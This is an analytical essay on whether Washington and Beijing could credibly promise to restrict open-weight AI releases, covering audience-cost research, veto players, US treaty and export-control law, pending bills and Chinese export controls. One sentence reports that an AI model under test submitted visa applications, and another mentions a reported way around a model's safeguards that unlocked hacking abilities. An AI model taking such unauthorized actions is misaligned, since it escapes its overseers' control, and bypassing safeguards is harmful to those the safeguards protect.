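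Survey experiments in China show that ordinary citizens disapprove of empty threats. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, repeated Tomz's design with 3,261 Chinese adults in 2014. Disapproval rose by 12 points when the government made a verbal threat and backed down, compared with 16 in the American study. The difference between the countries was larger when the government had gone further before backing down. When it had used force and lost soldiers, disapproval rose by 13 points in China and 32 in the United States. The respondents in China came from an online panel and were younger, more urban and better educated than the Chinese population.

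A second experiment by Li and Chen, with 2,114 respondents in 2015, is more useful here because it involves cooperation. In the scenario, China promised to join a United Nations peacekeeping mission, then either sent nobody or withdrew its troops midway. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher than when China had never promised to join. When asked why, 62% of those who disapproved mentioned damage to China's reputation and credibility. Chinese citizens can therefore object to a broken promise even when China's territory and pride are not directly at stake.

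One of their results fits badly with Weeks's emphasis on insiders. Across all the backing-down scenarios in the 2014 surveys, disapproval rose by 11 points among people outside the Communist Party but only 6.3 among members. With just 161 party members in the comparison group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Most party members are also far from the leadership, so their opinions are weak evidence about the few people who could remove Xi.

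Chinese leaders also have ways to reduce public disapproval when they back down. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) reports a 2015 experiment about a crisis with Japan, which found that leaders might reduce public pressure by threatening economic sanctions instead of war, invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting UN mediation, or stressing what a war would do to the economy. American military threats could make it harder for Beijing to concede. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) found that citizens disapproved more of inaction after explicit threats to use force, but approved of vague threats that were not carried out. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that leaders who complain of foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to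 act tough.

Foreigners do pay some attention to Chinese opinion. For *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) surveyed 799 international affairs experts about a hypothetical crisis. American experts were at first the most confident that China would back down, but once the scenario included Chinese public opinion, they and the British and Australian experts were more likely than others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. Dislike of China may also distort such judgements. For *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb and a co-author (2026) surveyed 13,051 people in 11 countries and found that negative feelings towards China predicted a belief in its resolve about as strongly as perceptions of its capabilities did. Both studies are about China's willingness to stand firm, and believing that public anger would stop Beijing from giving up territory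 is no particular reason to believe that it would stop Beijing from allowing a release of AI weights.

### Why sceptics doubt that audience costs matter

The survey experiments show how people react when a researcher describes a broken commitment to them in a few sentences. They do not show that leaders fear this reaction or that foreign governments rely on it. Snyder and Borghard searched the history of crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of either. They found no case in which a public that opposed a tough policy punished its leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did play a part, the public usually already wanted a hard line and had pressed the leader to make the threat.

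They also argue that leaders avoid committing themselves too clearly. The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression at places and with means of its own choosing, so almost any response, or none yet, could count as keeping its word. A leader can also escape a commitment by saying that it didn't quite cover what the other side did. The Shenzhen summit's undefined "minimum guardrails" leave plenty of room for such claims.

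In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and also found little evidence that audience costs had decided them. Defenders of the theory reply that if leaders avoid making threats they might have to abandon, the mechanism could be working even though the records show no one being punished. That could explain the missing punishments, but not why adversaries seem to have paid so little attention to the mechanism. According to Snyder and Borghard, authoritarian governments that received democratic threats did not perceive it as the theorists do. If that is true of Beijing today, an American president could have an angry and watchful electorate and still gain little credibility from it.

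Also in 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the statistical case, pointing out that the standard collections of disputes contain few threats of any kind, let alone successful ones by democracies, and measure success poorly. In a data set built to study coercive threats, those from democracies worked no better than those from other states. This criticism also weakens Weeks's evidence, which came from one of the older collections, and leaves no reliable statistical ranking of the two regime types, at least for threats.

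Some scholars think we should look at press freedom instead of elections. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that the theory implicitly requires a free press, because otherwise the public cannot reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. Slantchev reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which democratic leaders can generate audience costs only to the extent that institutions protect the media from political manipulation. Weeks's insiders would know about a retreat without newspapers, but when punishment depends on the general public, a free press gives the United States a real advantage.

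More recent work has moved away from hypothetical invasions. *To War or Not to War* (2025), a study of Japan, criticises the field's dependence on American respondents, who might have no direct connection to the disputes they read about. It cites a growing number of experiments on real disputes outside the West, including a 2024 study by Kohama, Quek and Tago. Many of these experiments examine how leaders can limit the backlash when they back down. This change of focus is sensible because a penalty constrains leaders less if they can reduce it through rhetoric.

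### From a threat of war to a promise about weights

Bearce and Cook (2015) note that scholars have extended audience cost theory from military crises to many other international commitments, and that experiments on how citizens react have had somewhat mixed results. A promise to restrain weight releases would be a difficult case for the theory.

In a crisis, the penalty for retreat builds up over days or weeks of public confrontation. A promise about weights might attract attention when it is signed and then go unmentioned for years. A breach would also be harder to recognize. If a president says that troops will go and they stay at home, anyone can see the contradiction. A government breaks a promise on weights by failing to stop a private company from releasing them. The upload is public, but people need test results to know that the model was above the threshold, and the company and the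 government may both dispute those results. Many voters would blame the company even if they accepted the results.

People who noticed a broken promise might not mind. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* argues that only interest groups and the attentive public watch an issue that gets little attention, and that ordinary voters join them as attention rises. Interest groups care about the policy itself. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) used an experiment on trade agreements to test whether people care more about consistency or policy. People who already had a view on trade, whichever side they were on, reacted little to learning that their leader had broken an agreement, and only those without an opinion reacted much. The same pattern for model weights would be a problem for audience costs, because most people following the subject would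 already have made up their minds, while those who might punish inconsistency would not be following it.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the penalty could shrink. Let n be the share of voters who learn of the breach and accept that it was one, c the fall in approval among them, and b the approval that the leader gains from people who wanted the release:

net political cost = n·c − b.

Suppose c is 12 points, as in the experiment on broken promises to stay out of a war, and half the voters notice. The audience cost is then 6 points before subtracting b. If the leader has a good excuse and c falls to 2, the audience cost is 1 point, and a 1-point gain from supporters of the release cancels it. The values of n and b are invented, and nobody has measured c for a promise about AI. A small group that gives money or controls votes in Congress can also matter more to a president than a point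 or two of approval.

### The American audience

Americans are wary of AI, so some might support a promise of restraint. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In an earlier Pew report that year, 58% worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. But Pew did not mention published weights or an agreement with China in either question. People who want stricter rules at home may not care whether Washington keeps a promise to Beijing, and those who distrust China may be pleased if Washington breaks it.

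The organised groups have been much more specific. On 24 July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry organisations issued a joint statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", arguing that open models strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, IBM and Palantir, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reported that the statement came amid growing speculation that the Trump administration might restrict open models, partly on national security grounds.

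The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued against responding with a prohibition. They were not asking Washington to break an agreement, because none existed, and some might accept a narrow threshold for the most dangerous models. But many would probably welcome a president's decision to let a disputed release go ahead.

They have also given a president an excuse for breaking the promise. The statement argues that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need access to models of comparable capability. A president could cite this argument when a new model crossed the threshold, add that security experts agreed, and present the breach as a prudent response to changed circumstances. A very similar excuse erased most of the penalty in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. However, opponents could produce their own experts, and the respondents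 in that experiment heard from no opposing experts.

Trump's position weakens the mechanism further. He cannot run for president again, so voters could punish only his party or its next candidate. And if he promised China a threshold and then dropped it, supporters who remembered his opposition to strong AI regulation might think he was keeping his word to them. A later president who campaigned on AI safety and hoped for a second term would have more to lose by breaking such a promise.

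### The Chinese audience

The Chinese public is more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos notes that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The answers do not measure attitudes to published weights, but they do not suggest that the public would punish the government for allowing too many releases.

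National pride probably works against restraint as well, because a threshold would hold back China's developers first. Anti-foreign protest helps make a threat believable because the crowd wants the government to stand firm, but a crowd seems very unlikely to demand that Beijing stop a Chinese company from publishing a world-leading model to keep a promise to the United States. Developers and users who rely on free models would have reasons to welcome the release, though their influence on the leadership is uncertain.

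The peacekeeping experiment is the best reason to expect some penalty, since many respondents thought China should keep its word for the sake of its reputation. But the researchers told respondents about the promise and the breach, whereas in reality people would depend largely on Chinese media and what censors left online. Censorship matters all the more because people would also complain online. Among those in the first 2014 survey who disapproved of the government's conduct, 52% said they would express it by forwarding relevant posts and 23% by writing their own, while 24% would do nothing, according to Li and Chen.

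Beijing could make a breach more damaging to itself by publicising its promise at home. If state media announced an exact threshold, named the test and presented the agreement as proof that China is a responsible power, a later reversal would be harder to hide and more embarrassing. Washington could watch for such a campaign. A promise that appeared only in an English-language statement would put much less of the leadership's reputation at risk.

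## Legal limits on Washington: what could bind or undo an American promise

Voters may not punish a president who breaks a promise about model weights, but Congress or a court might prevent the breach. If Congress must approve both making and abandoning a promise, a president cannot end it alone. American law contains limits of this kind, but most of them protect statutes, and a president can make or drop many international promises without changing a statute.

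### Why veto players might help

George Tsebelis, the political scientist who did most to develop the idea of veto players, argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart. In an invented example, possible policies lie on a line from 0, where developers may publish any weights, to 10, where they may publish none. The House of Representatives wants a 3, the Senate a 5 and the president a 7, and each prefers policies closer to its own position. All three are veto players because they must all agree to change the law. With no law in place, policy starts at 0. The House prefers any policy between 0 and 6 to having no law, and the Senate and president also prefer 5 to 0, so the three can pass a law at 5.

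Then the voters elect a president who wants a 1. The House would also like to weaken the law, but the Senate already has exactly what it wants, so the law stays at 5. Had the earlier president set the limit at 7 by executive order, the new one could have cut it to 1 on the first afternoon. But vetoes get in the way at the beginning too. If the House had wanted 0, there would have been no law to protect. (The example ignores the filibuster and the power of Congress to override a president's veto.)

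In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argued that legislatures make international promises more credible when they take part from the start, because the executive learns early what legislators are willing to implement. She also examined how American presidents choose between treaties and executive agreements, and found little sign that they use executive agreements to evade a hostile Senate. She argued that a president who did so would lose credibility, because foreign governments would expect trouble later.

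Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff found in 2002 that democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to form preferential trade agreements, and that pairs of democracies were about four times as likely as pairs of autocracies. This is weaker support than it may appear, because they counted agreements signed rather than agreements kept, and their explanation relies more on elections than on vetoes. Mansfield and Milner later found that additional veto players make trade agreements less likely.

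There is decent evidence that veto players make it hard for a government to give a promise. It is more difficult to show that they also keep it from withdrawing one, because a government that must satisfy many veto players will mostly sign agreements it already meant to keep.

### Ratification, polarization and turnover

Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz (2018) studied what presidents concede to win Senate votes on arms control. Sceptical senators tend to believe a hawkish president who says a treaty is safe, but a dovish one has to win them over with concessions, which the three call a ratification premium. To get the New START treaty with Russia through the Senate in 2010, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

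By this logic, Donald Trump could win approval for an agreement on weights with fewer concessions to senators than a president who had campaigned on AI safety. Such concessions could also undermine the agreement itself. Senators might demand tighter controls on chip exports to China in return for their votes, which would give Beijing less reason to keep its side.

Schultz had argued a year earlier that polarization makes bipartisan support for ambitious agreements harder to find and makes foreign policy swing further when the White House changes hands. A president who cannot find 67 senators will make a promise on presidential authority alone, which a successor can revoke, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement. Rachel Myrick goes further in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), arguing that extreme partisanship erodes the stability, credibility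 and reliability that scholars used to count as advantages of democracies.

This is a strong objection to any promise that depends on the president alone. It has less force against a statute, because parties that cannot agree on a new law usually cannot agree to repeal an old one. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress and had campaigned for years against Obama's health insurance law. A bill to repeal parts of it fell one vote short in the Senate that July. In December Congress abolished the penalty for going without insurance, but most of the law survived. Polarization makes Congress less likely to pass a law on weights, but such a law might well remain in force after the president who signed it leaves office.

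### Four forms a promise could take

| Form | Who must consent | Who can end it | Effect on developers at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice, the president alone | Usually none until Congress passes a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in each house | Probably the president, though only Congress can repeal the statute behind it | Binding if Congress writes the rule into the statute |
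| Sole executive agreement | The president | Any president | None beyond powers the president already has |
| Non-binding statement | The president or another official | Any later administration, without breaking international law | None |

The Constitution gives the Senate a vote on joining a treaty but does not mention leaving one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without settling who has the power to end a treaty. Four justices considered the issue a political question that courts should leave alone. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress as a body had not yet confronted the president. Later presidents have withdrawn from treaties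 on their own authority.

The Senate's two-thirds vote therefore makes a treaty hard to enter but does little to stop a president from withdrawing, which is a problem for the argument from veto players.

Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal. A December 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and Congress could put the same clause in a law on AI weight releases. It is unsettled whether such a clause would stop a determined president, since presidents regard withdrawal as their own constitutional power.

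A congressional-executive agreement needs only simple majorities in both chambers, although ending Senate debate usually takes 60 votes. Most American trade agreements take this form, as did the interim agreement on nuclear missiles that Richard Nixon signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires a treaty or legislation for any commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, so a president cannot make one alone. An administration could argue that a private company's model is not an armament, but senators might disagree if the agreement set its threshold by a model's ability to break into networks.

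Washington and Beijing's statements to each other about AI so far seem to belong in the last row of the table. Non-binding statements appeal to negotiators because they can be finished in weeks and need nobody's vote. A promise made this way could still hold, since a non-binding statement supported by a statute would be harder for a president to undo than a treaty with no statute behind it.

### Why the promise needs a statute

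To enforce a threshold, the government would have to forbid a private company from publishing something it owns. The government needs legal authority to do that, and an agreement with China does not create any.

*Medellín v. Texas* shows how the United States can defect involuntarily, breaking a commitment that its president has openly tried to keep. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans because American authorities had violated their right to contact their consulates. President George W. Bush accepted the ruling and instructed state courts to follow it, but Texas refused. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the treaties bound the United States under international law but were not enforceable in American courts, and that the president could not make them enforceable by memorandum. Texas executed José Medellín that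 August.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to a promise about weights, because its members must ban private parties as well as their own armies from making the weapons. The Senate consented in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the criminal law implementing it until October 1998. A delay of eighteen months would be serious for AI because, if open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they would reach a threshold set at today's closed frontier about a year before Congress passed such a law.

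A president may also decline to enforce a law. Congress voted in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Within days Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it, and he then extended the reprieve repeatedly. App stores can still remove TikTok if a president changes course, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Congress could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general sue to stop an upload.

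### Published weights and free speech

Export control law is the closest thing Washington has to a power over model weights. The Commerce Department administers it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern what American companies may send abroad or reveal to foreigners. Weights fit these rules fairly well. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a foreigner access to model weights is probably a "release" of technology, which triggers the controls.

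But Section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts published software and technology, meaning material that anyone can obtain without restriction, including from a public website. Harvard Law Review points out that the exemption reflects free-speech values. An open-weight release makes weights available to anyone, so export law applies more clearly to weights that a developer keeps to itself than to weights it releases openly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced controls on the weights of advanced closed models but not on published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

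Commerce could narrow the exemption without Congress. It did so in 2020 for computer files that a machine can use to make a gun, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights above a threshold would give Washington the legal power it lacks, though a later administration could restore the exemption.

Any such rule would invite a lawsuit under the First Amendment. The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. The government told him he needed an export licence, so he sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favour. It treated source code as a way for programmers to exchange ideas, and the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a requirement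 to get official permission before speaking. Courts are very reluctant to accept prior restraints.

*Bernstein* is a risk for a ban on publishing weights, but one the government could overcome. The court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. The panel also stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. People can read source code but not billions of numerical weights, although researchers do study and exchange weights for scientific purposes. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. The government could make the same argument about a model that attacks computer networks, and its case would be stronger for a narrow threshold than for a ban on all large open models.

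The panel's objections also suggest how to draft a statute on weights. Officials could refuse Bernstein a licence for almost any reason, had no firm deadline, and faced no adequate review by a court. A new statute could state the test a model must pass, give officials a fixed number of days to decide, and guarantee a prompt hearing. The test and the deadline would be useful outside court too, because Beijing could read them as easily as a judge could.

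A hearing takes time, and its result might depend on whether the weights stay private in the meantime. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to let a company called Defense Distributed post its gun files while its First Amendment case continued. The judges reasoned that if the company later lost, any files it had posted would stay online essentially forever, whereas waiting would harm the company only temporarily. The same reasoning applies to weights. But another court might decide that the delay itself is an unacceptable restraint on speech, and one such decision would be enough to allow an upload.

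### The order against Anthropic, June 2026

Washington can act quickly when it does not wait for clear legal authority, as the Commerce Department showed on 12 June 2026. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling the American AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all users.

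A complaint from another company reportedly prompted the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown cites press reports that a US company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that Commerce regularly sends to tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Most of these letters concern chips and chipmaking equipment bound for specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national and applied to models that had not previously been subject to export restrictions.

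Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and neither fitted well. One was a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, which does not obviously justify excluding a Canadian office worker. The other was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under that section, several agencies are meant to identify the technologies together first, with a chance for the public to comment. Neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review reports any such process before the letter went out.

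A more basic difficulty was that a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its drafters thought the department lacked it. In Commerce's defence, Harvard Law Review mentions distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a vast number of another model's answers. But in comparable cases the export rules don't treat the mere possibility of laborious copying as a release.

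On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after eighteen days and before any court had decided whether it was lawful. The suit was still pending when Mayer Brown published its analysis that day. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from ordinary judicial review, so challengers must generally argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

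The government got more than it had asked for within a day, and the law mainly served to make the order look doubtful afterwards. This does not fit the usual picture of Washington as slow but bound by law. Anthropic had good reasons to obey first and argue later, because a wilful breach of the export rules can bring up to twenty years in prison and a developer would not want to endanger its many other dealings with the government.

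This suggests that, for a promise to Beijing, Washington's risk of involuntary defection may be lower than its laws imply, but that its risk of voluntary defection is higher, because Lutnick could impose, narrow and drop the restriction without a vote in Congress. Just Security contrasted the order with the administration's previously loud support for a hands-off policy on exporting models. It also reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. If so, officials might not use the same power against a company they like.

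The case is only indirect evidence about open models. Fable and Mythos were closed, so Anthropic could switch them off and later back on. Such a letter would have to reach an open-weight developer before the upload, and a developer that disliked the idea of a licence would have a reason to hide its plans from officials, or even to publish early.

### What developers must do before release

Since June the administration has relied mainly on requests. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The government's testing centre, CAISI, also has agreements with developers that let it evaluate models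 before their public release, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses it.

Open models appear to fall outside the scheme. The White House has declined to publish the testing framework, but according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), reports suggest that it applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A source familiar with a briefing on the framework told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state-of-the-art or as a national security risk. If those reports are right, the only federal procedure for examining models before release excludes open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

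At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promised internal controls, staff with the authority to oversee them, outside audits and a board committee to review compliance. The White House announced no means of enforcement, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Morally binding" is Trump's description.

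Trump then created a task force to follow this up, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, which he announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the name follows an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which adopted a charter in mid-October and told developers to report incidents. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) traced the group's first action to an episode in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

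In early December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The schedule includes no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

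None of these steps makes a release depend on the government's approval. The SI Force's authority over them comes from the companies' consent, so *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the September document as a path to self-regulation. The steps also do not mention open weights. An auditor might examine an open model before release but could not stop the developer from publishing it. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all signed the industry statement against premature restrictions on open weights two months before joining the commitment.

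Some observers nevertheless think the voluntary label is misleading. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That view is understandable after June, because any company that refuses a request knows Commerce may send it a letter. On the day Lutnick eased the order, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Such pressure can keep a dangerous model private for a few weeks, but it is a poor basis for a promise to China. No statute requires the requests, so a later administration could stop making them without repealing anything.

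### The bills in Congress

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals that would replace requests with legal powers. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | How it could stop a release | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
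| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | The government may block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, so far without the Republican who co-led the original |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | The Commerce Secretary may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |

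Hashim and colleagues do not distinguish between open and closed models in their comparison. They describe the powers as depending on how advanced or dangerous a model is, so all three bills could probably stop an open-weight release if the final definitions count publishing weights as a release.

The MONITOR Act would best suit a promise about weights, because developers would need official approval before releasing them. If officials were slow or had not heard of a model, it would stay private. Under the FRONTIER Act, as described, officials would have to notice the danger and intervene before the upload. The SAFE AI draft falls between the two. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment, so officials should at least know about the models in advance. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures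 would take effect only after 18 months.

A separate bill under negotiation in the Senate could fail to cover open models even without explicitly excluding them. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a power to block unsafe releases. No text was public in mid-September. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. An open model six months behind these companies' best would not be among the most advanced, but it could still exceed an agreed threshold for cyberattacks. A law meant to support an agreement with China would therefore have to cover any model above a fixed level of danger, however it ranked against others.

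Under the same proposal, a company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. That right would help the law survive a First Amendment case, but it would also let a judge cause an involuntary defection unless Congress required the weights to stay private until the final appeal was decided.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan and Schiff. But Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, according to Duball, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the terms of the earlier example, the president is now near 0, and the vetoes that would one day protect a law on weights now make it hard to pass one.

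Even a successful bill might bind developers more tightly than it binds the government. A Commerce Secretary who can block a dangerous model can also allow it, and an official who grants licences can grant one to a model above the threshold. Either decision would be a voluntary defection from the agreement, but legal under US law. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid officials to approve any such model and give someone outside the executive branch the right to sue if they did.

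## Power without legal limits in Beijing

A statute and a judge might stop an American president from breaking a promise about model weights. China has statutes too, and its officials cite them, but no Chinese court or legislature can hold the party leadership to a rule it wants to drop. This lets Beijing act quickly, but a well-known argument from English history holds that the same freedom makes its promises less credible.

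### The English crown and its lenders

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast asked why English governments found it much easier to borrow after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and had often repaid late. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying on more than a million pounds of debt, most of it owed to London's goldsmith-bankers. A king who hoped to borrow again had some reason to pay, but North and Weingast thought it too weak in wartime, when he needed money at once and might lose his throne before a good reputation could help him.

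After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and could inspect royal spending, and from 1701 the law prevented the king from dismissing judges at will. A king who wanted to default would have had to overcome Parliament, which had just replaced his predecessor. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Lenders charged the government 14% on a long-term loan in 1693, 8% on the Bank of England's loan a year later, and 3% by the 1730s.

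Later historians doubt that the constitution had so large an effect. Gregory Clark (1996) examined returns on land and other private assets between 1540 and 1800 and found no sign that owners felt safer after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and moved with wars and political upheavals, which would be surprising if lenders had trusted Parliament's checks from the start. David Stasavage proposed that it also mattered who held the veto, with borrowing cheaper when the Whigs, the party that many of the government's creditors supported, were in control.

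Stasavage's point is a problem for both Washington and Beijing, because the crown's lenders had allies in Parliament, whereas a foreign government has few in its rival's institutions. Beijing would have to hope that enough members of Congress wanted to defend a release threshold for American reasons.

Still, the core of North and Weingast's argument applies to China. A ministry that can ban a release by order can lift the ban the same way. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but party leaders decide who sits on it. Chinese courts cannot hear lawsuits against acts of state in foreign affairs, or direct challenges to a ministry's generally binding rules, so nobody could sue to keep a release ban in force.

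Beijing already runs its trade controls this way. In December 2024 it stopped approving, in principle, exports to the United States of certain dual-use goods related to gallium, germanium and antimony. In November 2025 the commerce ministry (商务部, 2025) suspended that ban for about a year with a one-sentence order. This reversal suited Washington, but Beijing could drop a ban on weight releases just as easily.

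### What Beijing can order

Few people doubt Beijing's power over its AI firms. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means".

Officials have discussed using that power. In the month before 8 July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of them said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. One said officials had also considered making any leak of proprietary AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

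In April, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that its founders began in China and later moved abroad. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export control law. The order suggests that moving a company overseas does not put it beyond Beijing's reach. But Beijing gave the order after the deal, and it could not similarly reverse a release of model weights.

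In May, Chinese legal experts at a roundtable proposed something close to a release threshold. The Straits Times, citing a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, reported that they suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools with the authorities. More advanced technologies would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be limited to domestic use. Publication in the court's journal does not make the proposal official policy. The domestic limit would also be hard to enforce for open weights, since a single copy that left the country would defeat it.

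### The October draft

The government's next step was much less strict on open models. On 16 October the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 23 AI technologies. The ministry said the changes were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

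| What a Chinese company might do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export a model trained on the state's most sensitive data | Prohibited |
| Export technology for generating malicious code with AI | Prohibited |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Publish the weights of a restricted model | Needs a licence, which is automatic |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or interface | No licence needed |
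| Share a model whose weights are already public | No licence needed |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the ban on models trained on sensitive data. Caixin (财新网, 2026) reported that the restricted category includes models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

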